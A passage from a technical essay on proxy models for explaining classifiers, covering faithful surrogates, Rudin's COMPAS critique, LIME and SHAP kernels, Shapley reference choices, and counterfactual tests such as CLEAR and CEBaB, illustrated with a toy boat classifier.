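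Arguing that global proxies were never meant to explain a single response amounts to rejecting the opening premise. This defence works for a proxy offered as a summary of outputs, but not for the claim that a classifier "relies on" a feature, because that claim implies that changing the feature would change at least some responses.

### Proxies that match the classifier exactly

The argument does not hold if a proxy matches the classifier on every possible input. Setting a feature to 0 produces another input, on which the two functions also agree, so the proxy correctly predicts the effect of the change.

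Vidal and Ferry call a proxy faithful if it agrees with the original model on every input, and empirical if it need only agree on a finite set of inputs. Their leading example of a faithful proxy is the "born-again tree", which Vidal and Schiffer proposed in 2020. The original model is an ensemble, a large collection of decision trees that jointly decide the class. The algorithm finds the smallest single tree that gives the same prediction as the ensemble for every input. This takes a lot of computation. Even deciding whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. The smallest exact tree may also be too large to read.

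Related methods shrink the ensemble instead of replacing it. As Vidal and Ferry describe it, Emine and colleagues' 2025 method reweights the original trees, setting many weights to zero, and searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles disagree. If it finds one, it adds a constraint to rule out that disagreement and reweights the trees again, repeating until no such input remains. In 2026 Yajima and Matsui limited the guarantee of agreement to inputs that resemble the data, and Akkerman and colleagues limited it further, to inputs on which the original ensemble is also confident.

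These limits allow more compression, but they also mean that the argument from equal outputs applies again. If x1 equals x2 in every plausible photograph, then "p = x2" fully meets the relaxed requirement, but the guarantee does not cover the input produced by removing the sail from B. Matching the class also does not determine the probability. The tree with one test for the hull and one for the sail gives the same class as the two-route classifier on every input, but it does not show that the hull fixes the probability at B at 0.60.

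### Rudin's criticism and the COMPAS proxy

Rudin argues that a completely faithful proxy would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary, and that any other proxy is wrong for some inputs. A proxy that agrees with the classifier 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box. An engineer fixing a fault also has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

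The 10% matters less when the classifier is still available, because anyone can run both models on the case in question and discard the proxy's account if the outputs differ. Rudin's point that a proxy may use different features from the classifier is more serious, because this check can't detect the difference, and both simple proxies pass it at B.

Rudin's real-world example is COMPAS, a score used to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with those two features. She thinks this may be the main flaw that criminologists found in ProPublica's analysis.

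An invented example shows how a linear proxy can go wrong in this way. Suppose a score is 1 for anyone under 25 and 0 for everyone else. In the available data, the members of group P are aged 20 or 40, and the members of group Q are all 30. The following proxy fits every one of them perfectly:

score = 1.5 − 0.05 × age + 0.5 (for members of P only)

In the proxy, belonging to P adds half a point at any given age. The real score doesn't depend on group membership, so moving a person from P to Q wouldn't change their score. The proxy uses the group term because a straight line in age can't reproduce a sudden step at 25.

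Rudin's point doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. She says only that it may not depend on race, and a score that never uses race can still be higher on average for one racial group. ProPublica's model could be evidence of such a pattern, but it could not show that race was an input to the score or that changing a defendant's race would have changed the result.

According to Rudin, COMPAS is a black box because it is secret rather than complex, since its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. She compares it with a three-rule model, produced by a machine-learning algorithm called CORELS, that matched its accuracy on data from Broward County, Florida. The three-rule model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin suggests that the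 law ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well or, failing that, require reporting of how accurate interpretable models would be.

Her proposal helps less where no readable model performs as well as an opaque one. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many real problems are like this, and cites the view that doctors should use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. People who use an opaque model will still want some account of what it does.

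### What a global proxy is still good for

A proxy can be a useful summary even when it misidentifies the causes. Rudin herself gives the example of a neural network that read X-ray images and had picked up on the word "portable" in some of them, which described the equipment, not the patient. She says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. A proxy that mentions an odd feature gives an engineer a reason to test that feature.

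Liu and Yang's audit gives some idea of how well this works. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a risk factor that worked in reverse. Without being told about the flaws, the language model found the planted one in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang fixed in advance. Most of those described real but small steps in the model's output, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model.

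Proxies account for only part of this success, because the language model could query the medical models freely as well as write formulas for them. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws using queries alone. The false alarms show why a proxy's suggestions need to be checked against the classifier.

A proxy may be the only option when a system is closed, since a defendant or a journalist can't make a company publish its formula. If the system accepts queries, outsiders can try changed inputs. If they have only a record of past inputs and outputs, they can't intervene, and a model fitted to that record may be the best description they can get. That model should be used only to describe how outputs vary with features among the recorded cases. Vidal and Ferry note that explanations can be manipulated, and someone free to choose among proxies of similar fidelity can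 pick one that makes an unfair model look fair.

A proxy can also match a classifier closely without predicting the true outcomes as well as the classifier does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear proxy to its predictions. The proxy's R² against the network's predictions was 0.92. Against the true costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained on those costs, and 0.67 for the proxy. The proxy reproduced most of the network's behaviour but lost the part that made the network better than a simple model. It is less surprising that the ordinary linear model beat the proxy, since only the ordinary model was trained on the true costs.

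In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of the income range. The linear proxy's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10%, even though the network's predictions were worse in the top 10%. The proxy predicted less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the top 10%.

Eshbaugh's networks predict quantities and are not classifiers. His results show that a proxy can follow a network closely and still miss what makes its predictions accurate, which is a different failure from the one in the argument from equal outputs. He doesn't test whether the proxy depends on the same features as the network, and a proxy can pass his test even if it doesn't. For example, when x1 always equals x2, "p = x2" predicts boats exactly as accurately as the two-route classifier, but it is wrong about what would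 happen if the sail were gone.

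## Proxy models fitted around one input

A proxy fitted around one input has to explain a single response, so summarising the classifier's outputs isn't enough. But it is based on better evidence than a global proxy. The methods that produce it, the best known of which are LIME and SHAP, change the input in hundreds or thousands of ways and record the classifier's response each time.

### How LIME works

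Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the input with features that a person can understand and that can be on or off. For a text, each word is a feature. For a photograph, the features are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. In the original input every feature is on.
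2. Create perturbed inputs by switching off random selections of features. A switched-off word disappears from the text, and a switched-off superpixel turns grey.
3. Run the classifier on each perturbed input and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each perturbed input a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few of the on/off features to the recorded probabilities, so that errors on heavily weighted inputs count most.

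The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. A large positive coefficient marks a word or patch that supposedly raised the probability.

The weights come from a function called the kernel:

weight(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here z is a perturbed input, D is its distance from the original, and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, only inputs that keep nearly all their features count for much. With a large σ, every perturbed input counts about equally. LIME then looks for the proxy g that minimises

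sum over all z of weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, z′ is the list of which features are on in z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any sum with more than K features, which amounts to a hard limit. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they choose them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares. In their experiments on product reviews they set K to 10 and used 15,000 perturbed inputs.

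In one example, Google's Inception network gave a photograph probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic. LIME highlighted the fretboard among the patches that favoured "electric guitar", which makes the mistake easy to understand.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Switching patches on and off can't capture some behaviour, such as labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro". Also, if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that fits it. They suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed inputs and showing the result to the user.

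### Shapley values and kernel SHAP

SHAP starts from a different problem, that of dividing a joint gain fairly among the players who produced it. The standard answer in cooperative game theory is the Shapley value. To apply it to a classifier, treat the features as players and the probability as the gain. Switch the features on one at a time, note how much the probability changes when feature i arrives, and average that change over every possible order of arrival. This gives

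φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the output with only the features in S switched on.

In input B of the two-route classifier, hull and sail are both at 0.6, and they can be added in only two orders. Adding the hull first raises the probability from 0 to 0.60, and adding it second raises the probability from 0.54 to 0.60. The hull's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.33. Adding the sail raises the probability by 0.54 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.27. The two values sum to the whole response, 0.60.

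Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and several other methods produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The constant and the feature numbers must add up to the model's response, and a feature that is absent from the input must get zero. The third condition, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall.

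The formula requires an output for every combination of features, and 20 features already have more than a million combinations. Lundberg and Lee's kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample, using the same kind of weighted fit as LIME but with a different kernel:

weight = (M − 1) / (C × k × (M − k))

Here k is the number of features that are on, and C is the number of ways of choosing k features from M. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the proxy to match the classifier exactly in those two cases. With 20 features, a combination with either one or 19 on has a weight of 0.05, while a combination with ten on has a weight of about one millionth. So LIME's kernel favours inputs close to the original, while SHAP's gives inputs with almost everything missing as much weight as inputs with almost nothing missing. SHAP has no width to adjust, and its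 results are local only in the sense that they divide up the classifier's response to one input.

### Perturbed inputs are interventions

The argument from equal outputs is much weaker here than against a global proxy, because nearly all the inputs used by LIME and kernel SHAP are changed versions of the one being explained. Each perturbed input sets some features to a replacement value and leaves the others alone, so the classifier's output shows the effect of an intervention on this input. At B, a single LIME query would show that the proxy "p = x2" is wrong, since removing the sail changes the proxy's output but not the classifier's.

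An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues supports the point that trying many combinations finds features that one-at-a-time removal misses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one input, so they knew which features an explanation should list. On two collections of product reviews, LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that these models used. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential remaining word, did substantially worse on the trees because changing a single feature often had no effect, as with the class at B.

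Recovering the right features is an easier test for a proxy model than predicting what happens when they change. A coefficient is an average effect over many perturbed inputs, most of which lack other features too, and it can be far from the effect of removing the feature from the original input. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) ran LIME on a classifier that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise, using a handwritten digit that contained the shape. When the shape was spread over p superpixels, each received a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). For four superpixels that is 0.125, yet removing any one of them takes the output from 1 to 0, a change eight times as large. The coefficient is correct as an average, because a superpixel makes a difference only when the other three are present, which is true of one random combination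 in eight.

### How the kernel width changes the answer at B

At B the on/off features have only four combinations, so it is possible to work out LIME's fit without any sampling. The classifier returns 0.60 with both features on, 0.54 with the hull off, 0.60 with the sail off and 0 with both off. If all four count equally, the best weighted sum is

p = 0.135 + 0.33 × (hull on) + 0.27 × (sail on)

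These coefficients equal the Shapley values, which always happens with two features and equal weights but not in general with more features. The constants differ, however. SHAP's proxy has a constant of 0 and returns exactly 0.60 at B, the input being explained, while LIME's returns 0.735 there.

Narrowing the kernel changes the coefficients. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) showed in *GLIME* that LIME's weighted fit is equivalent to an unweighted one in which each feature stays on independently with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At B the hull's coefficient is therefore 0.06q + 0.60(1 − q), and the sail's is 0.54(1 − q). The table assumes no penalty on coefficient size.

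| Kernel width σ | Hull coefficient | Sail coefficient | Proxy at B | Proxy with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.735 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.145 | 0.639 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 0.600 | 0.521 |
| Very narrow | 0.06 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Classifier (fall when the feature is removed) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

With a very narrow kernel, the coefficients are exactly the effects of removing each feature alone, while a very wide kernel divides the credit between two features that can replace each other. The sail's coefficient is therefore 0 with the narrow kernel, which a reader will take to mean that the sail was irrelevant, and 0.27 with the wide one, which suggests that it mattered almost as much as the hull. Both values are correct, but they measure different things, and LIME's output doesn't indicate which one the reader is seeing.

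No kernel width gets everything right, either. The narrow fit is correct when one feature is removed, but it predicts a probability of 0.54 when both are removed, and the true value is 0. The wide fit is closer when both are removed, but it is off by 0.135 on all four inputs. At input A, where the hull has no effect, the wide fit still gives it a weight of 0.05, because the faint hull would matter slightly if the sail were missing.

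The kernel's width can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Lundberg and Lee used an invented sickness score in a study with human participants. The score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, curing either one raises the score from 2 to 5, so a very narrow kernel gives each symptom a coefficient of −3. With equal weights, each gets +1, which is also its Shapley value. The sign changes at a width of about 1.4. A doctor who concluded from the Shapley values that treating this patient's cough would lower the score would be wrong.

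### What the coefficients converge to

Mathematicians have worked out, mostly for tables of numbers, what LIME outputs when it uses many perturbed inputs. Tabular LIME divides each feature's range into bins, by default four with equal numbers of cases. Each feature then becomes an on/off feature, which is on if the perturbed value falls in the same bin as the original.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a slightly modified version on linear functions, for which the correct answer is obvious. Each coefficient was proportional to the function's slope for that feature, and features the function did not use got zero. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width. For the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equally steep. With a width of 0.53,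 the second coefficient vanished. They also proved that the proxy's error at the input itself is not zero in general, which agrees with the 0.735 at B.

Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), covers the default version and a much wider range of models, and derives an explicit formula for the coefficients in the limit. For a wide kernel, a feature's coefficient is proportional to the model's average output when that feature stays in its bin, minus its average output overall. Features the model doesn't use still get zero, up to sampling noise, which is an advantage that a global proxy can lack. Garreau and Mardaoui found that a similar formula holds for images, which gives the same 0.33 and 0.27 at B.

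A drawback is that the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls in. Suppose hull and sail values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so that each has a bin from 0.5 to 0.75. Then B, at (0.6, 0.6), is in the same bins as a photograph at (0.55, 0.74), and tabular LIME gives them the same explanation apart from noise. That explanation can't be right about both, because only removing the hull lowers the probability at B, while only removing the sail lowers it in the other photograph, from 0.67 to 0.55.

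### How local is local enough?

Fitting the proxy more tightly around the input seems a natural way to fix these problems. LIME's tabular version doesn't do this by default. It samples from the whole range of the data and relies on the kernel to give distant cases less weight. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, trained a random forest on points arranged in two interlocking half-moons and drew the class boundaries that LIME's proxies implied for three inputs. The three boundaries had similar slopes, although the forest's own boundary ran in different directions near each input, so the proxies partly reflected the classifier's overall shape.

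Laugel and colleagues then measured local fidelity, which is how well the proxy predicts the classes the classifier assigns in a small sphere around the input. They compared standard LIME, a version of LIME whose kernel they had narrowed for each dataset, and their own method, which finds the nearest input that gets a different class and samples around that point instead.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME with narrower kernel | Sampling at the nearest boundary |
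|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel helped a lot on the half-moons but little or not at all on the other datasets, while moving the sample to the boundary helped on all of them. However, moving the sample means that the proxy describes the classifier near a different input. This is an advantage for someone who wants to know what would change the class. The nearest boundary point to B is about (0.50, 0.56), and samples around it show that the class changes only if both features fall. But the proxy explains less directly why the probability at B was 0.60.

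A very small neighbourhood has its own drawback, because high local fidelity guarantees correct predictions only for interventions that stay within the region where it was measured. Within a distance of about 0.04 of B, the hull always sets the probability, so the crude proxy "p = x1" matches the classifier perfectly and is correct about any small change to the photograph. But it is badly wrong about removing the hull, which is a large change that leaves the neighbourhood.

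Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of that region coverage, and balance it against fidelity and complexity. A proxy that holds only in a tiny region is of little use, so for equal fidelity and complexity they prefer more coverage. In their half-moons experiment, the coefficient of one feature was positive in the largest region they tried and negative in the smaller ones. They recommend fitting proxies over a range of sizes and looking at how the explanation changes, instead of searching for one correct size. This gives more to interpret to a reader who wanted one list of reasons, but it seems sensible, since a change of sign shows that the feature's effect depends on how big a change the reader has in mind.

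### Different answers on different runs

Because LIME chooses its perturbed inputs at random, two runs on the same photograph can produce different explanations. Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on a photograph, with different random seeds and 16,384 perturbed inputs each time. The Jaccard index of the two explanations, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common, was below 0.4.

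They trace the problem to the kernel. For a photograph with 20 patches and the default width of 0.25, a perturbed image missing one patch gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one missing half of them gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one random image in 50,000 keeps at least 19 patches. The weights are then so small that the regulariser, a penalty on large coefficients, dominates the fit and pushes every coefficient towards zero. So a user can't get the correct single-removal effects at B just by choosing a very narrow kernel. To fix this, they use a version of their GLIME framework that draws perturbed inputs close to the original, instead of drawing distant ones and giving them low weights. It converges on the same coefficients as LIME with far fewer queries.

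It is less clear how far this diagnosis applies to everyday use of LIME, because descriptions of its default kernel differ. Tan and colleagues use a squared distance that increases by 1 for each missing patch. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, the default for images is the cosine distance, which rises much more slowly. With the same nominal width of 0.25, the cosine distance gives an image missing half its patches a weight of about 0.5, and Garreau and Mardaoui find that this penalty hardly matters. Anyone reporting a LIME explanation should therefore state the distance measure as well as the width.

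Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Using all four combinations at B removes the randomness, and a wide kernel then gives the sail 0.27 every time.

### Non-linear local proxies

Much recent work replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible model. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) sample from a ball around the input and fit a spline model, which joins straight pieces with different slopes and can include interactions between features. On five tabular datasets, with three types of classifier and a range of kernel widths, their method's typical error in matching the classifier was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same kind of sampling with a linear proxy. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so much of the improvement came from better sampling and not from the splines. The comparison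 somewhat favours both newer methods, since the test points came from the same kind of ball as their training samples.

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) build the proxy from a decision tree rewritten as a small neural network. They fit an ordinary tree to the perturbed inputs, then make its sharp splits gradual and adjust them all together to match the classifier better. They report consistently higher fidelity than with the usual LIME proxies on several tabular datasets.

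Input B shows what such flexibility can repair. Adding one term for the combination of hull and sail gives

p = 0.60 × (hull on) + 0.54 × (sail on) − 0.54 × (both on)

This proxy matches the classifier on all four combinations, so it correctly predicts the effects of removing the hull, removing the sail and removing both. No plain weighted sum can get all three right. The kernel width no longer matters, because the proxy has no errors to trade off against each other. The explanation is fully causally grounded for these on/off interventions.

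The gain disappears if the method then reduces the proxy to one number per feature. Shrestha and colleagues add together the contributions of all terms that involve the same feature or the same interaction. A reader who sees only the totals for single features can't see the interaction that made the proxy accurate. Reporting the interaction separately solves this for two features, but 20 features have 190 pairs, and the explanation soon becomes as hard to read as the proxies with over a hundred terms that a language model wrote for the stroke classifiers.

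Higher fidelity also doesn't settle which neighbourhood and replacement value to use. Some of the other measures used to compare these methods can give correct explanations lower scores. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos score "regularity", the similarity between explanations of neighbouring inputs. The hull sets the probability at (0.6, 0.6), but the sail sets it at (0.6, 0.7), so a correct explanation has to change abruptly between those two photographs, which would lower its regularity score.

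### The dispute over SHAP's missing features

The calculations so far switch a feature off by setting it to 0. SHAP usually switches features off differently, and researchers disagree about how it should. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output among inputs that share the known values of the features in S. This is an observational expectation, because it depends on which features tend to occur together. To make it practical to calculate, they then assume that the features are independent and average over the missing features without regard to the known ones. The result is an interventional expectation, because it corresponds to setting the known features and letting the others vary as they normally would.

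The two can assign very different credit. Suppose a classifier ignores the sail, so that p = x1, and that hull and sail always match in the data and are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The input to explain is (0.6, 0.6) and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.1 of credit to divide between hull and sail.

| Features known | Observational average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
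| Hull | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sail | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Credit for the hull | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Credit for the sail | 0.05 | 0 |

The observational version gives the sail half the credit because the hull can be inferred from the sail, even though changing the sail would never alter the output.

In *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) used Pearl's distinction between observing a variable and setting it to argue that the interventional version is the right one. They argued that what Lundberg and Lee present as an approximation is better than the definition it approximates, and that later attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the observational version more accurately are a mistake.

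Janzing and colleagues have the better argument on what caused this classifier's response. The observational version can credit a feature the classifier ignores, and an explanation that does so fails the third condition for causal grounding, however natural the inputs behind it. But the observational version does avoid off-distribution inputs, such as a photograph with a hull of 0.6 and a sail of 0.2, which does not exist in this example. It also measures how informative each feature is about the output, which an auditor looking for features that stand in for race may want to know.

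However this dispute is settled, Shapley values also depend on the choice of reference. In the two-route classifier, the observational and interventional versions agree if hull and sail are independent and evenly spread. The average output is then 0.635, above the 0.60 at B. With that average as the reference, the Shapley values are −0.015 for the hull and −0.020 for the sail, whereas a reference of 0 gave 0.33 and 0.27. The new values explain why B scored lower than average, and the earlier ones explain why it scored higher than a photograph with neither feature. Users who see only the numbers can't tell which comparison was made.

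More generally, a classifier can behave differently on perturbed inputs than on ordinary ones, and methods that learn only from perturbed inputs will then describe the wrong behaviour.

### Do these explanations help people predict the classifier?

One defence of averages is that people find them natural. Lundberg and Lee told participants about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5. When participants divided the credit, their answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The payment rule is the same kind of function as the two-route classifier, and the second man is like the sail at B, since the group would still have earned $5 without him. The result is good evidence that Shapley values match how people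 share credit, but it doesn't show that people who read them would correctly predict what happens without the second man.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier. They deliberately trained a bad one to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures for longer without explanations, but the change is large. It shows that LIME was good at suggesting a general fault, which is easier than measuring how much the snow contributed to one prediction.

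Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's outputs on new inputs and on changed versions of inputs whose outputs they had already seen. They compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation, on text and tabular data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped on tabular data. On the changed inputs, only one of their own methods clearly helped, which explains an output by comparing the input with typical examples. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. This weakens the defence based on what people find natural, because an explanation can seem right to readers without making them better at predicting what the classifier will do.

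## Testing a proxy by changing the input

Hase and Bansal tested people by changing an input and asking them what the model would do with it. Researchers can test a proxy the same way, and the best reply to the case against proxies depends on this test. If a proxy correctly predicts how the classifier responds when someone removes the sail or raises an applicant's income, then what the proxy implies about those changes is true of the classifier, even though the two are different functions.

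### What a proxy has to match

Given the argument from equal outputs, matching the classifier on recorded inputs is not enough, so the proxy has to be tested on changed inputs. The tester has to state how large the changes are, what replaces a removed feature, and whether features change one at a time or together. At input B, the crude proxy "p = x1" passes a test of small changes but fails when the hull is removed. The changed inputs should not be used to fit the proxy, and the remaining errors have to be small enough for the decision at hand.

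A proxy that passes earns causal claims about inputs and outputs over the tested range, but it does not earn claims about the steps in between. *How far can observation take us*, which studies small neural networks, calls a proposed explanation observationally faithful over a set of inputs if it gives the same output as the full model on every one of them, and asks whether that is enough to pick out the right explanation. For the steps in between, it isn't. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, so the formula

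p = (x1 + 0.9·x2 + |x1 − 0.9·x2|) / 2

gives the same probability as the two-route classifier for every possible photograph. At B it gives (0.60 + 0.54 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.60, and it is right about every removal. But it reaches the answer through a sum, 1.14 at B, that a program comparing the two routes never calculates. Someone who asks what the sail contributed loses nothing by reading this formula. An engineer trying to repair a faulty step in the program would be looking for a sum that isn't there.

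### CLEAR and the distance to the class boundary

White and Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, built a test of this kind into a local proxy. They were dissatisfied with LIME because it reports coefficients without checking what they predict. They recorded the probabilities implied by LIME's equations in an online iris-flower tutorial and found that about 20% were off by more than 0.4.

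Their method, CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression), works as follows:

1. Change one feature of the input in regular steps, leaving the others alone, and query the classifier until the class flips. Record the size of the change, and repeat for each feature.
2. Generate 50,000 artificial inputs and record the classifier's outputs.
3. Select about 200 of them that lie near the original input and cover the region from it to just beyond the class boundary.
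4. Fit a regression to those 200, forcing it to return the classifier's own response at the original input. It may include squares and products of features.
5. Use the regression to calculate how far each feature would have to move to flip the class, and compare the answer with the recorded change.

The fidelity error is the difference between the estimated change and the actual one. In one example, a network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. In the data's rescaled units, the patient's glucose had to fall by 0.557 to flip the class, and the regression estimated 0.512, an error of 0.045. For a second patient, the errors were 0.37 for glucose, 0.17 for body mass index and 0.18 for age. White and Garcez count an estimate as a success if its error is below 0.25, so the second patient's glucose estimate failed.

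They compared CLEAR with LIME on five datasets, using 100 test inputs from each and repeating every experiment 20 times with fresh artificial data. The table gives the percentage of successful estimates. For the last column, the regression data also included the actual boundary points from the first step.

| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with boundary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
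| Iris | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The last column overstates CLEAR's performance, because there CLEAR is fitted to the same points that the test uses, each with ten times the weight of an ordinary point. The middle column is a fairer measure. LIME's low scores should be read with its purpose in mind, since its designers never meant it to locate class boundaries. White and Garcez accept this, but argue that the test is appropriate because an explanation ought to answer what-if questions.

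Their most useful finding is that a proxy can have a high R² or usually agree with the classifier's class while its boundary estimates often fail. In one experiment on the income data, CLEAR's regressions had an average adjusted R² of 0.97 on the nearby inputs and agreed with the network's class 98% of the time, but only 59% of their boundary estimates were successful. On the credit data, LIME's equations assigned the right class to more than 94% of the test inputs but had a success rate of 12%.

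CLEAR's own score has a gap too, which the two-route classifier makes visible. At input A, lowering the sail by 0.244 flips the class, while no change to the hull alone does. Consider the proxy

p = 0.9·x2 + 0.5·(x1 − 0.1)

The proxy returns the correct 0.72 at A and places the boundary for the sail correctly, so its fidelity error is zero. But it implies that removing the hull would lower the classifier's output by 0.05, when the output would not change. Fidelity error misses this mistake because it is measured only on features that can flip the class by themselves. At B neither feature can, so the error can't be measured there. White and Garcez suggest adding boundary points reached by changing several features at once, which would help at B.

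More accurate regressions are also longer. On the diabetes data, the success rate without boundary points was 42% with at most eight terms and 62% with at most 20. CLEAR's reports at least let users drop terms and see how much fidelity they lose.

### CEBaB and causal proxy models

A program can easily lower a glucose reading in a table, but making a restaurant review less complimentary about the food requires someone to rewrite it. For *CEBaB*, Abraham et al. (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable, changing what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. In one of the paper's illustrations, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter gets four stars. When the review is edited to call the lobster terrible, it gets two.

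The result was 15,089 texts. Five people labelled every text for each of the four aspects, and five gave it a star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect was the one the editor intended. The edits are still imperfect interventions, because many replaced much of the wording, and a rewritten sentence can differ in tone or length as well as in what it says about the food.

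With such pairs, anyone can measure the effect of an aspect on a classifier that predicts star ratings:

actual effect = (output on the edited review) − (output on the original review)

An explanation method has to predict this effect from the original review alone, and its error is the distance between the predicted and actual effects. Abraham and colleagues tested six published methods on BERT, a language model they had trained to assign one to five stars. They compared these methods with a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the aspect labels that the edited one should have, runs it through the classifier and subtracts the output for the original. The baseline best captured the direction and size of the effects, and only two of the published methods matched the best result on any measure.

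One of those two, S-Learner, is a global proxy, a logistic regression that imitates the classifier's outputs from the four aspect labels. Neither it nor the other methods had edited reviews to learn from. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a proxy on such reviews in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. A causal proxy model starts as a copy of the classifier, including its weights, and then trains on two tasks. The first is to reproduce the classifier's output for an ordinary review. The second is to predict the classifier's output for an edited review, given only the original review and a signal for the change, such as "food becomes negative". In the simpler version, the signal is an extra token added to the text.

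Wu and colleagues trained some proxies on 19,684 pairs with human edits. They trained others on 74,574 cheaper pairs, in which the second review was a different real one that matched the first on every aspect except the one being changed. These are the errors in explaining BERT, with lower numbers better:

| Method | Overall error | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each measure | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
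| S-Learner, given the human edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Causal proxy, matched real reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Causal proxy, human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

For scale, moving all of the classifier's probability from one star rating to another would change the overall measure by 1.41. An error of 0.45 is a large improvement, but it is still big enough that answers about a particular review could easily be wrong.

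Wu and colleagues infer from S-Learner's small gain that the proxy improved because it was explicitly trained to predict changed outputs, and that extra data alone would not have been enough. This is plausible, but S-Learner could hardly have used the extra data well, because its input is only four labels, while the causal proxy takes the whole review as input and starts with the classifier's own weights.

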